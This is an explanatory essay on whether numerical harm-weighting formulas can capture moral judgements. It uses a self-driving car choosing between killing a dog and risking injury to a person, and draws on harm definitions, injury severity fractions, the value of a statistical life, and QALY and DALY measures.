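# Can numerical harm weights capture moral judgement about lives, risk of injury and animals?

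## What a harm-weighting scheme is and what it would have to capture

A harm-weighting scheme is a rule for choosing between options that may each hurt someone. It gives every possible injury and every possible victim a number, multiplies by the probability of the injury, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the lowest total. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) describes a case that seems well suited to such a rule, in which a self-driving car must either kill a dog with near certainty or take a 5% risk of injuring a human.

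Researchers have suggested a value-of-life scale, which gives each kind of victim one number. A ranking would not be enough. Even if a person matters more than a dog, the dog will almost certainly die, while the person, with a 5% chance of injury, will probably be unhurt. Weighing these outcomes requires knowing how much more the person matters. The researchers' own driving experiment used only collisions that were certain to happen, so no participant faced the 5% risk.

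### The formula, and what it implies for the dog

A harm leaves its victim worse off than some baseline, which is the state with which one compares the outcome. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, take the amount of a harm to be, roughly, the gap in utility between the two, where utility is a number for how well things go for the victim. Severity expresses the size of the injury as a fraction of a death, from 0 to 1. Probability is the chance that the injury happens if the car takes the option in question, and severity times probability is the expected harm. The weight says how much a given harm to one victim counts against the same harm to another. Put together:

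score of an option = sum, over everyone it might hurt, of (probability × severity × weight)

If one victim could suffer several different injuries, each injury gets its own term in the sum.

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a similar formula for a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving two vehicles. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, but the crash will be severe unless the bus returns to its own lane, which is unlikely given how far it has drifted. For each path, the software would list the possible outcomes, multiply the severity of each by its probability given that path, and add the results. Goodall calls this a primitive form of the calculation and thinks severity is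 its "most morally difficult component".

Goodall's version has no separate weight, so any difference between victims has to be included in the severity number. Keeping the two apart is clearer, because people can agree on how bad a broken leg is compared with a death and still disagree about how much harm to a dog should count. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) proposes a design for driving software that separates them. The software computes the harm to each road user from the change in speed at the collision, scaled by a constant for how vulnerable that kind of road user is, and multiplies it by probability. It uses this harm alongside a second quantity, the road user's "ethical valence", and a further deliberation step picks the action.

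Now the dog. Give the human a weight of 1 and the dog a weight of *d*. Killing the dog has a probability of about 1 and a severity of 1, so that option scores *d*. Endangering the person scores 0.05 × *s*, where *s* is the severity of the injury. The lower total wins, so the scheme spares the dog only if

*d* > 0.05 × *s*

| Severity of the possible injury | The dog's weight must exceed | As a share of a person |
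|---|---|---|
| 1 (death) | 0.05 | one twentieth |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | one two-hundredth |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | one two-thousandth |

"Injuring a human" covers anything from a bruise to a fatal wound, so the threshold varies just as widely. Two people with the same views about dogs could therefore disagree about the case only because they picture different injuries. The vagueness of "near certainty" matters much less. If the dog's chance of dying is 95% instead of 100%, the threshold rises from 0.05 × *s* to about 0.053 × *s*.

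### Four assumptions

Anyone who uses the formula assumes that any two harms can be compared, that harms add up, that a harm counts in proportion to its probability, and that weights stay the same from one situation to another. A person could accept some of these assumptions and reject the rest.

A worked table shows what follows from assuming that all harms are comparable. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reproduces one from a Google patent about a self-driving car stuck behind a truck at an intersection. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view of the traffic light, at some risk. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing the information that a camera provides from the car's current position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also gives a penalty of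 1. A 0.001% chance of hitting a pedestrian therefore counts exactly as much as a 10% chance of losing the camera's information. Goodall notes that the magnitudes are only examples, but any finite magnitudes would produce ties of this kind at some probabilities. Assuming comparability also rules out the view that some harms have no common measure, so that neither is worse than the other and they are not equally bad.

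If harms are added up, killing enough dogs will score at least as high as killing one person, as long as a dog's weight is above zero. Suppose the weight is 0.01. Then killing a hundred dogs scores the same as killing one person, and a lower weight only raises the number of dogs. A sum also leaves out who bears the harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies, each of which does one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under one policy the 1,000 are picked at random, and under the other they all come from one identifiable group, such as a poor minority. The totals are identical, but most of us would feel quite differently about the two policies.

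A harm-weighting scheme must also account for probability. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how the two combine. A harm-weighting scheme multiplies them, so halving the probability halves the expected harm. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person therefore counts the same as a policy that gives each of *n* people a 1-in-*n* chance of the same harm. Beckers and colleagues, who take this comparison from Heidari and colleagues, think the two policies feel very different, and they consider replacing each probability with an adjusted one. Goodall also doubts that harm should scale in proportion to probability, and would have the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely. Applied to the dog as well as the person, this would give the 5% chance less weight relative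 to the near-certain death and make it easier to justify saving the dog. An adjustment that inflates small probabilities, as people often do, would make it harder.

Constant weights may be the formula's least noticed assumption. The dog counts for the same fraction of a person whether that person is the car's passenger, a pedestrian on the sidewalk or someone who has carelessly stepped into the road. Sütfeld and colleagues list such carelessness among their open questions. They also believe that no ground truth in our moral intuitions applies across contexts, so they want weights fitted to the setting in which a car will use them. If they are right, a dog's weight taken from unavoidable collisions might be useless for deciding how fast to drive past a park.

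One can repair the formula where an assumption fails. Beckers and colleagues, for instance, add a fixed penalty whenever a policy falls disproportionately on a group listed in advance. But somebody has to choose the groups, the size of the penalty and the threshold for "disproportionately", and the original weights don't determine any of those choices.

### What "capture" could mean

Suppose someone produced a full set of weights. Saying that they capture moral judgement could mean at least three things.

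Harm weights might predict people's judgements. This is the main aim of Sütfeld and colleagues, who want a car's decisions to agree with the ones humans make in the same context. The weights might instead put the options in the morally correct order, whatever people think. Or they might guide a decision that someone can defend to those it affects. Goodall's 2016 paper leans towards this last aim. He thinks the public may come to accept a car's behaviour if the way its software distributes risk is transparent and has a coherent justification.

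For the dog these are plainly different questions. One can find out what drivers do by watching drivers. Whether the dog's death is worse than a one-in-twenty chance of hurting somebody is a question that no amount of watching settles. And a manufacturer has a further problem when the 5% comes up and a person in hospital learns that the car swerved for a dog. (What the manufacturer owes the dog by way of explanation is hard to say. In practice the explanation would go to its owner.)

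Harm weights can predict people's choices well without being correct. Goodall gives the example of a driver who avoids a collision by pushing a nearby vehicle into oncoming traffic. This is realistic, and a model trained on real crashes would learn it, but hardly anyone would call it right. Beckers and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's observation that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, presumably because they overestimated the chance of another attack. The increase in road deaths was larger than the number of deaths the avoided flights could have caused. Weights that predicted these choices perfectly would also have recommended driving, while the correct weights, whatever they are, would have been poor predictors of what people did.

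One reply is that human judgement is the only evidence we have about morality, so a model of it is the best available guide to what is correct. This argument has some merit, and Goodall proposes a way to improve the evidence by having people score possible crashes without the time pressure of a real one, then training a model on those scores. This would remove panic and perhaps some selfishness, but not prejudices that people keep after careful thought. A model that fitted their scores perfectly would reproduce those prejudices.

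Even a correct ranking of outcomes can lead to a decision that is hard to defend. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises expected harm will always hit that rider. That may be the less bad outcome, but the rider can still complain that buying protection made them the preferred target, and Goodall thinks many people would find the rule unfair. A correct ranking could also come from a neural network whose workings nobody can explain, which would leave little to say to the victim.

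Conversely, a manufacturer that ignores age can truthfully tell everyone on the road that their life counted as much as anyone else's. If it is worse for a child to die than for a very old man, which people dispute, the manufacturer's rule will sometimes pick the worse outcome while remaining easy to defend. It will also wrongly predict the choices of anyone who would have saved the child.

### Why somebody has to decide beforehand

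A human driver who meets the dog needs no weights. She brakes or swerves in a fraction of a second, and other people judge her afterwards with some allowance for the shock. Automation, as Goodall points out, replaces her instinct with logic that a programmer wrote, perhaps years earlier. The same logic may run in millions of cars. Suppose someone decides in advance that a fleet will always take the 5% risk to spare the dog, and the case arises a thousand times. The fleet will spare about a thousand dogs and injure about fifty people.

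Rules written in words have not settled the question. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the German transport minister, concluded that cars must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury. The rule doesn't mention probability. Read strictly, it requires a car to kill the dog to spare someone a one-in-a-million chance of a scratch, and a looser reading doesn't settle the case of the 5% risk. The commission doubted that any programming for choices between one human life and another could be beyond ethical question, because so much depends on the actual situation and on judgements that courts make in hindsight. Germany's road traffic act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as amended up to May 2026, requires driverless cars to give the protection of human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable,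 and forbids them to weight people by personal features when lives are at stake. It sets no figure for a non-fatal injury or a small chance of one.

Strict priorities that leave out probability also create a practical problem. Goodall discusses a proposal by Gerdes and Thornton under which a car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. If a crash with another vehicle were likely, such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing it, even though braking would have led to a slow and much milder collision. A formula that multiplies by probability and severity avoids that mistake. It also always returns an answer, even if that is to hold course, but in the dog's case somebody must first supply values for *s* and *d*.

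## Measuring the size of a single harm

Whether the car should spare the dog depended on *s*, the severity of the person's injury, which the formula takes as given. To measure *s* for even one victim, somebody has to choose a baseline and a severity scale. Either choice can change which option scores best, even before anyone compares one victim with another.

### The baseline

Most philosophers who write about harm start from the counterfactual comparative account. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives the usual version, on which an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off without it. This gives the obvious answer in many crashes. If a car kills a dog that would otherwise have gone on living, the harm is the loss of the rest of the dog's life.

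*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) retells a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. On the comparative account, the heart attack therefore did not harm him, which is hard to believe. Philosophers call this the problem of preemption, and it could easily arise on a road. Suppose a car kills the dog, but a second car is following so closely that it would have killed the dog a moment later. On the comparative account, the first car does the dog almost no harm.

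The account also implies harm where there seems to be none. In one example, Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. On this account, Batman has harmed Robin, because Robin would have been better off with the clubs. Adam Wingårdh's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) argues that accounts of this kind get most standard cases of harm wrong, not just unusual ones like this.

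Beckers and colleagues try to repair the account with a default utility, a level of well-being that counts as normal or acceptable for the person in the situation. They define the harm that an act does to one person as follows:

harm = (default utility or utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower) − utility of the actual outcome

If the result is negative, the harm is zero. If there are several alternatives, the largest harm counts. The act must also have caused the outcome, and the test for this may hold other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and, if the default is being alive, harmed him. Robin's default is presumably to have no new clubs, so Batman does him no harm. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received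 clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him.

A restaurant tip shows why the definition uses the lower of the two numbers. Alice's meal costs $100, and the customary tip is $20. If she has only $5, with no way to get more, and leaves $1, she harms the waiter by $4, because $5 is the most she could have left. If she has $30 and leaves $20, she does him no harm, although she could have left more.

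Beckers and colleagues also discuss a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car on a highway in eight seconds. Its human driver, Bob, would have ten seconds to respond to an alert, which is too long, so the software steers into the safety fence instead. Bob is injured, but less badly than if he had hit the car. His utility might be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after hitting the car. Steering into the fence then leaves him 0.5 better off than hitting the car would have, but it harms him by 0.5 if the default is no injury. The researchers accept that the software harmed him and leave the manufacturer to argue that the harm was justified.

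That causes trouble for software that must pick the least harmful option, though it may be a fair account to give Bob afterwards. Under the numerical definition, hitting the stationary car would also harm Bob by 0.5, because the fence was the only alternative. The two options tie, even though hitting the stationary car leaves him much worse off. If the fence left him at 0.4, hitting it would count as a harm of 0.6 and hitting the stationary car as a harm of 0.4, so the software would choose the worse crash. Beckers and colleagues have a stricter notion that counts no harm when the alternative would have been worse, which ranks the two crashes correctly. They leave it out of their calculations because they think it rarely matters.

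### Two medical examples

A doctor can operate on a patient or prescribe medication that keeps her stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery kills her with probability *p*, which is less than one half, and otherwise restores her to full health, a utility of 1. If the default is full health, medication harms her by 0.5 whenever surgery would have cured her. A failed operation also harms her by 0.5, because medication would have kept her stable.

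| Default | Expected harm of medication | Expected harm of surgery | Less harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full health (1) | 0.5 × (1 − *p*) | 0.5 × *p* | Surgery |
| Stable on medication (0.5) | 0 | 0.5 × *p* | Medication |

If *p* is 10%, lowering the default cuts the harm of medication from 0.45 to 0 and leaves the harm of surgery at 0.05. (For the first row, Beckers and colleagues give 0.5 and *p*, the shortfalls from full health without the cap at the alternative outcome, but the choice is the same.) Beckers and colleagues think the lower default makes sense for a patient who has got used to the medication, since she need not risk a disaster when something good enough is guaranteed.

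But with the lower default, medication wins however small *p* is. The doctor would have to refuse an operation that cures all but one patient in a million, because a scheme that only adds up harms gives no credit for improvements above the default. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) avoids this by scoring each option as its expected utility minus λ times its expected harm, where λ measures how averse one is to doing harm. Its baseline is the result of a default action. If that action is medication, surgery wins whenever *p* is below 1/(2 + λ), which is one third when λ is 1 and one tenth when λ is 8.

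Richens and colleagues give their own example, a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
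| Patients harmed, by the definition of Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, by the definition of Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default action. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so it harms nobody. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so it harms 10%. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options at once and make being cured the default. On this measure, Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients, because Treatment 2 would have saved four fifths of the 20% who die after Treatment 1. Treatment 2 causes the deaths of all 20% it kills, including those whom the disease would have killed later.

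Beckers and colleagues object that, if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Minimising harm would then mean preferring no treatment to Treatment 2, although half the patients would die without treatment and only a fifth with Treatment 2. The objection is decisive against anyone who minimises harm alone, but it has less force against Richens and colleagues, who subtract harm from utility. By their formula, Treatment 2 still scores higher than no treatment unless λ is above 3. Another odd consequence of using a default action is that, if the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and causes a terrible allergic reaction has done no harm. Similarly, a carmaker that chose its own standard manoeuvre as the default could never harm anyone by performing it.

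The 10% figure also depends on what would have happened to the same patients without the treatment, which nobody can observe. It assumes that Treatment 2 is equally likely to kill those who would have recovered and those who would have died. By this definition, the treatment would harm nobody if it killed only patients who were going to die anyway, and 20% of patients if it killed only those who were going to recover. The recovery rates would be identical in all these cases. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) reports that the statisticians Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". The paper derives such decision rules from axioms, which shows that they are coherent but doesn't help estimate the unobserved outcomes.

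### Is harm too confused a notion to use?

So much depends on the baseline that harm may not be definite enough to measure. Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and recommends replacing it with better-behaved notions. He thinks the counterexamples to the comparative account look fatal and that no other account has won wide acceptance. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* considers the comparative account and the main causal one, on which harming people means causing them to be in a bad state, and concludes that probably neither is true.

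Beckers and colleagues reply that much of the confusion comes from talking loosely about causes. Anyone who writes down a causal model has to state which events depend on which, and this resolves cases like the cannonball. The remaining disagreement is about the default. People who dispute whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may have different defaults in mind. Beckers and colleagues consider it an advantage that the default can vary.

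This answers the charge of confusion well, because two people who disagree about euthanasia can now say exactly where they differ. It is less useful to a programmer, whose driving software has to run on one default. Choosing that default is partly a moral decision, because it settles what each person is entitled to expect. Bradley's alternative also has a drawback. If we drop harm and look only at how well people end up, the two treatments are equally good, and the doctors' preference for the first looks like a mistake.

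These problems mostly don't arise in the dog's case, because the dog and the person are both unhurt when the choice comes up, and that is the natural baseline for each.

### The severity scale

Even with a baseline in place, counting how many people end up worse off can't replace a severity scale. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show why in *Counterfactual Harm*, using an invented example about latent tuberculosis. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die within a year and the rest stay as they are. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with a highly resistant strain. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the others with a less resistant strain.

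Counting how many patients are worse off gives a small loss the same importance as a death, and this can make choices go in a circle. Strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones would, but weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds worse off than no treatment would. Anyone who switches treatment whenever at least as many patients gain as lose will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

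Ranking the outcomes from worst to best is also not enough, because a scheme has to specify how much worse one injury is than another. Sawant and Stensrud score six possible outcomes, from death to a complete cure, on two scales that put them in the same order. The scores are 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 on the first scale and 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 on the second. On the first, strong antibiotics average 6 points, weak ones 5 and no treatment about 4.2. On the second, the order of the treatments reverses, with no treatment averaging about 6.7, weak antibiotics 5.8 and strong ones 5.

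Official numbers for road injuries start from the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes as anatomically based. The scale rates each injury by its threat to life, up to 6 for a virtually unsurvivable one. A person with several injuries is given the level of the worst one. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) assigns each level a fraction of a death, and FMCSA, the truck safety regulator, still uses the same fractions in its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). Using these fractions for *s* also determines how much the dog must count before the car should take the 5% risk.

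| Level | Fraction of a death | The dog's weight must exceed | As a share of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | 0.00015 | about 1/6,700 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | 0.00235 | about 1/430 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | 0.00525 | about 1/190 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | 0.0133 | about 1/75 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | 0.02965 | about 1/34 |
| 6, unsurvivable | 1 | 0.05 | 1/20 |

The department multiplies these fractions by the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Its current *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts that value at $14.2 million in 2025, so preventing a serious injury is worth about $1.5 million.

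### What the fractions measure

The US Department of Transportation says the value of avoiding an injury should ideally be based on what potential victims would pay to avoid it. Such estimates usually exist only for an average injury that causes a lost workday, so the department uses lost health instead. Spicer and Miller (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis of Quality Adjusted Life Years Lost*, explain how this loss is measured. Four physicians rated how much each kind of injury typically affects mobility, thinking, daily activities, the senses, pain and appearance, and for how long. Researchers added data on lasting inability to work. They then used surveys to combine all these losses into one number, on a scale where perfect health is 1 and being dead is 0.

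Losses within a year are combined by multiplying the shares of health that remain after each one. The CDC, the US public health agency, gives the example of a 40-year-old woman with a broken shoulder blade who has severe pain for two weeks and moderate trouble moving for six. If the pain took away 20% of a year's health and the trouble moving took away 10%, she would keep 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% and lose 28%. The official fraction for an injury level is the average share of remaining healthy life that people with injuries at that level lose.

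The fractions depend on what is measured. An older US table, in *Value of Statistical Life 2009 Dollars*, compares the comprehensive costs of injuries, which include economic losses and lost quality of life. It puts a severe injury at 0.20 of a death and a critical one at 0.67. Estimates of lost health also depend on the baseline. Nyman, Barleen and Kirdruang, in *Quality-adjusted life years lost from nonfatal motor vehicle accident injuries*, re-estimate the losses from what they consider a more realistic starting quality of life. Someone whose quality of life falls from 0.85 to 0.6 in a crash has lost 0.25, whereas measuring from perfect health would give 0.4.

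Paralysis is a hard case for these numbers because the scale sorts injuries by threat to life, while the fractions are supposed to reflect life afterwards. A spinal injury that leaves a passenger unable to walk may be as likely to kill as an internal injury that heals completely. The two then belong to the same level and get the same fraction. The department warns that each fraction is an average over everyone whose worst injury is at that level. An average is fine for judging a regulation that will affect thousands of crashes, or for a car that can predict only the level, but it is misleading for a car that can predict which of two manoeuvres endangers the passenger's spine.

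A separate figure for paralysis would solve that problem, but someone would still have to decide how paralysis compares with death. Suppose a car must either paralyse its passenger for certain or take some risk of killing her. If the paralysing injury counts as critical, the official fraction implies that the car should accept any risk of death below 59.3%. If it counts as severe, the limit is 26.6%. The standard gamble, a survey method that Spicer and Miller describe, asks people what risk of death they would accept to avoid living in a given state of health. Some would presumably refuse even a 5% risk of death to avoid paralysis, and others would accept far more than 59.3%. A few might prefer certain death, and a severity scale from 0 to 1 has no number for an injury that someone considers worse than dying.

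## Whether one life can be worth more than another

Every death counts as 1 on the official severity scale, whoever dies. Someone who thinks a child's death is worse than a very old man's has to express this through the weights, and many people find unequal weights for human beings repugnant.

Immanuel Kant gave the classic explanation in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he contrasted price with dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, while something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant thought human beings have dignity because they are capable of morality. An identical car would largely compensate the owner of one wrecked in a crash, but another child could not compensate the parents of a passenger who was killed.

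People who cite Kant against harm weights usually object to unequal weights, but his contrast between price and dignity also counts against equal ones. If two strangers each have a weight of 1, the death of one offsets the survival of the other. This treats them as equivalents, and Kant held that a person has no equivalent. One can reply that a number may guide a choice without implying that anyone is replaceable. A driver who has to hit one of two people can steer towards the one more likely to survive without thinking that the person she spares makes up for the person she hits.

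The question is difficult partly because "the value of a life" has several meanings. A person's worth is the standing that entitles her to the same respect as anyone else. The benefit of survival is what she gains by going on living, which depends on how long and how well she would live. The price of risk is what people will pay to make a death slightly less likely. These three can vary independently. A billionaire with a month to live has the same worth as anyone else. He would gain only a month by surviving a crash, but he might pay a fortune to slightly reduce his risk of dying in one.

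### The argument from equal worth

The case against unequal weights has two premises:

1. All persons have equal worth.
2. The weights in a harm-weighting scheme express the worth of the people they belong to.
3. Therefore the weights must be equal.

The first premise looks safe when comparing a 20-year-old with an 80-year-old, because it is hard to see how sixty years could raise or lower a person's worth, whatever that worth is based on. It also looks safe for a patient who uses a wheelchair and one who does not. Kant's own explanation is less secure for a patient with advanced dementia, who may no longer be capable of moral reasoning, and for a baby, who is not capable of it yet. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), based equality on what he called a range property, which everyone within the range has equally, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it. A clever person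 therefore has no more worth than a slow one. This does not settle who falls within the range. A broader test, such as having a life that can go well or badly, would include every conscious patient, but it would also include the dog.

The second premise is much easier to doubt. Weights are meant to compare equal harms, and death may not harm a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old equally. An American of 20 can expect about 60 more years, and one of 80 about nine. A higher number for the 20-year-old might only reflect that she has more to lose. Ronald Dworkin made the general point in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) with the example of a parent whose two children have the same disease, which is killing one and making the other uncomfortable. The parent would not show them equal concern by tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine.

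This defence of unequal weights works less well for disability. Suppose two 40-year-old patients both expect to live to 80 and want to, but one of them is disabled. Anyone who gives her a lower weight because she has less to lose must hold that her remaining years are worth less to her than the other patient's are to him, and she may well deny it.

Equal weights change the car's choices only when combined with the claim that the size of each person's loss doesn't matter when lives are at stake. If weights expressed only worth, and differences in loss went into the severity term instead, the death of the 20-year-old would have a higher severity and the car would make exactly the same choices as before. John Harris offered a reason for ignoring the size of the loss in *The Value of Life* (1985). He argued that everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their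 life, and that nobody knows how long that would have been.

This is appealing for the two pedestrians, but less so in extreme cases. If one person would die within a minute whatever the car did, hardly anyone would toss a coin to decide whether to save her or the 20-year-old. So the size of the benefit seems to matter at least sometimes, and the dispute is over how much.

Whether one life can be worth more than another also affects what happens to the dog. If weights are proportional to remaining years and the 20-year-old has a weight of 1, the 80-year-old has a weight of 9/60, or 0.15. If the 5% risk is a risk of death, the dog is spared only if its weight exceeds 0.05 when the younger pedestrian is in danger, as before, or 0.0075 when the older one is. A dog with a weight of 0.01 would therefore be killed to protect the younger pedestrian but spared at the older one's risk.

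### The price of a small risk

Governments already use a price of risk, the value of a statistical life. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, explain how to calculate it. If people pay $10 on average to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, the value is:

$10 ÷ (1/100,000) = $1 million

The people in a town of 100,000 would together pay $1 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. Economists call this life statistical because nobody knows whose it is. They estimate the payments from what people spend on safer cars or bicycle helmets, from the extra wages for dangerous jobs, and from surveys.

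The current US transport figure of $14.2 million corresponds to an average payment of $142 for a 1-in-100,000 reduction in the risk of death, or to a worker wanting an extra $1,420 a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed at work. This doesn't mean the worker would accept certain death for $14.2 million, or could raise that sum to avoid it.

Hubbell and Krupnick say that this number is "emphatically not the value of a human life", and the way it varies supports them. The US Department of Transportation put it at $9.1 million in 2012. It has since risen by more than half because prices and real incomes have risen, not because Americans have gained dignity. In 2016 the European Union's railway agency used fallback values of about €1.7 million for preventing a death in Bulgaria and €6.5 million in Luxembourg. These may be reasonable estimates of what each population would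 give up for safer railways, but they would be morally indefensible as weights for a car deciding between a Bulgarian and a Luxembourger.

Within the United States, richer people also pay more to reduce their risks, but agencies use one average for everybody. Using one average is a moral decision, or at least a political one, because the payments would support a different number for each income.

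Adjusting for age has caused more trouble. One way is to put a price on each year of life. If the average person in the underlying studies had 40 years left, $14.2 million would come to $355,000 a year. Preventing the death of an 80-year-old would then be worth about $3.2 million, and of a 20-year-old about $21.3 million. But what people will pay does not fall in proportion to the years they have left. In a 2007 survey of 801 people in Singapore aged 40 and over, willingness to pay was only about 20% lower among those aged 70 or more. One reason may be that older people have savings and few better uses for them. Anyone who wants to lower the figure for old people in proportion to their remaining years therefore has to argue from the size of the benefit rather than from what old people would pay.

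The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried assigning a lower value to the lives of people over 65 in its 2003 analysis of an air pollution plan called Clear Skies. Critics called this the "senior discount", and the economists Thomas Kniesner and W. Kip Viscusi say agencies have avoided devaluing the lives of older people since the outcry.

In 2024, by contrast, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that doubled the value for people under 18, to $26 million, for testing how much its results depended on the figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages. Its reasons were mostly practical (Federal Register, 2026). The doubling rested on only four surveys, some of parents in Milan and Orlando, about deaths from illness rather than from faulty products. The value of reducing someone's risk would have halved when she turned 18.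 The guidance also invited the suspicion that the commission was inflating benefits to justify rules it already wanted. The commission also worried that the reasoning behind the guidance could lead it to neglect older people.

None of this shows that a child's death is no worse than an adult's. The commission pointed out that it can still give priority to children when it chooses which hazards to regulate, and that Congress has sometimes waived the cost-benefit test. An agency that gives children priority will spend more to prevent a child's death than an adult's, which in practice gives children a higher weight without stating a number.

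### Leaving the number out

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). In its economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". The uncertainties it listed include how strongly low concentrations affect health and how to value deaths. The agency will still report tonnes of emissions. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson told reporters that not monetising health effects is different from not considering them.

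The turbine analysis shows how hard it is to keep those two things separate. According to its tables, the rule saves industry a net $34 million to $87 million from 2025 to 2032, at a 3% discount rate. The rule also lets some large, efficient turbines emit more nitrogen oxides than the alternative turbines would have, but the analysis describes this harm only in words, so it adds nothing to the dollar total. Viscusi, in comments to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance publication, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented".

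Hubbell and Krupnick answer the charge of false precision by pointing out that the EPA had for decades published ranges and confidence intervals with its best estimates, and that expert panels had repeatedly reviewed the methods. The turbine analysis gives single figures for costs that are also uncertain. Hubbell is not neutral, since he led the EPA team that built its software for estimating these benefits. They seem right that uncertainty is a reason for a wide range, and a range for lives saved would rarely include zero when the evidence that fine particles kill people is this strong.

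The omission can matter a great deal. In *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, Resources for the Future, the research institute where Hubbell and Krupnick work, estimates that the health benefits lost through the EPA's September 2026 repeal of greenhouse gas standards for power plants are alone worth more than twice the agency's estimate of the cost savings. Using its models, the institute estimates that the repeal, together with finished and proposed changes to vehicle standards, would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. Both environmental groups and the oil and gas industry have challenged the turbine rule in court (Bloomberg Law, *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule*, 2026).

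The EPA did not appeal to dignity, but its decision shows a risk for those who do. Someone who refuses to give lives a number because lives are above price needs another way to make them count, such as a strict priority for human life. If their cell in a table of costs is just left blank, they don't count at all.

### The size of the benefit

Health economists usually measure the benefit of survival in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One year in full health is 1 QALY, and a year in a state rated 0.7 is 0.7 of a QALY. The value of saving someone's life, in QALYs, is the sum of the years she gains, each multiplied by its rating. The table applies this to four people, with invented ratings. The last column shows equal-value life years, a rival measure that counts each added year of life equally, whatever its rating.

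| Person saved | Years gained | Rating | Lives | QALYs | Equal-value life years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 80-year-old | 9 | 0.8 | 1 | 7.2 | 9 |
| 40-year-old, not disabled | 40 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 40-year-old, disabled | 40 | 0.7 | 1 | 28 | 40 |

Disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, count health lost rather than health gained. A death counts as the loss of the years the person would otherwise have lived, and each year lived with an illness or disability counts as the loss of a fraction of a year. Christopher Murray and colleagues developed the measure in the early 1990s for the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the damage that different diseases do around the world. They used the same target lifespan in every country, so a death at 20 counted as much in a poor country as in a rich one.

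They did not treat all ages alike, however. The original DALY multiplied a year lived at age *x* by

0.1658 × *x* × e^(−0.04*x*)

The age weight is zero for a newborn, rises to about 0.68 at age 5 and a peak of 1.52 at age 25, then falls to 0.54 at age 80. With this weighting, the 60 years lost by the younger pedestrian count as about 66, and the nine years lost by the older one count as about 4.3. The younger pedestrian's death therefore counts more than 15 times as much as the older one's, compared with nearly seven times without the age weights.

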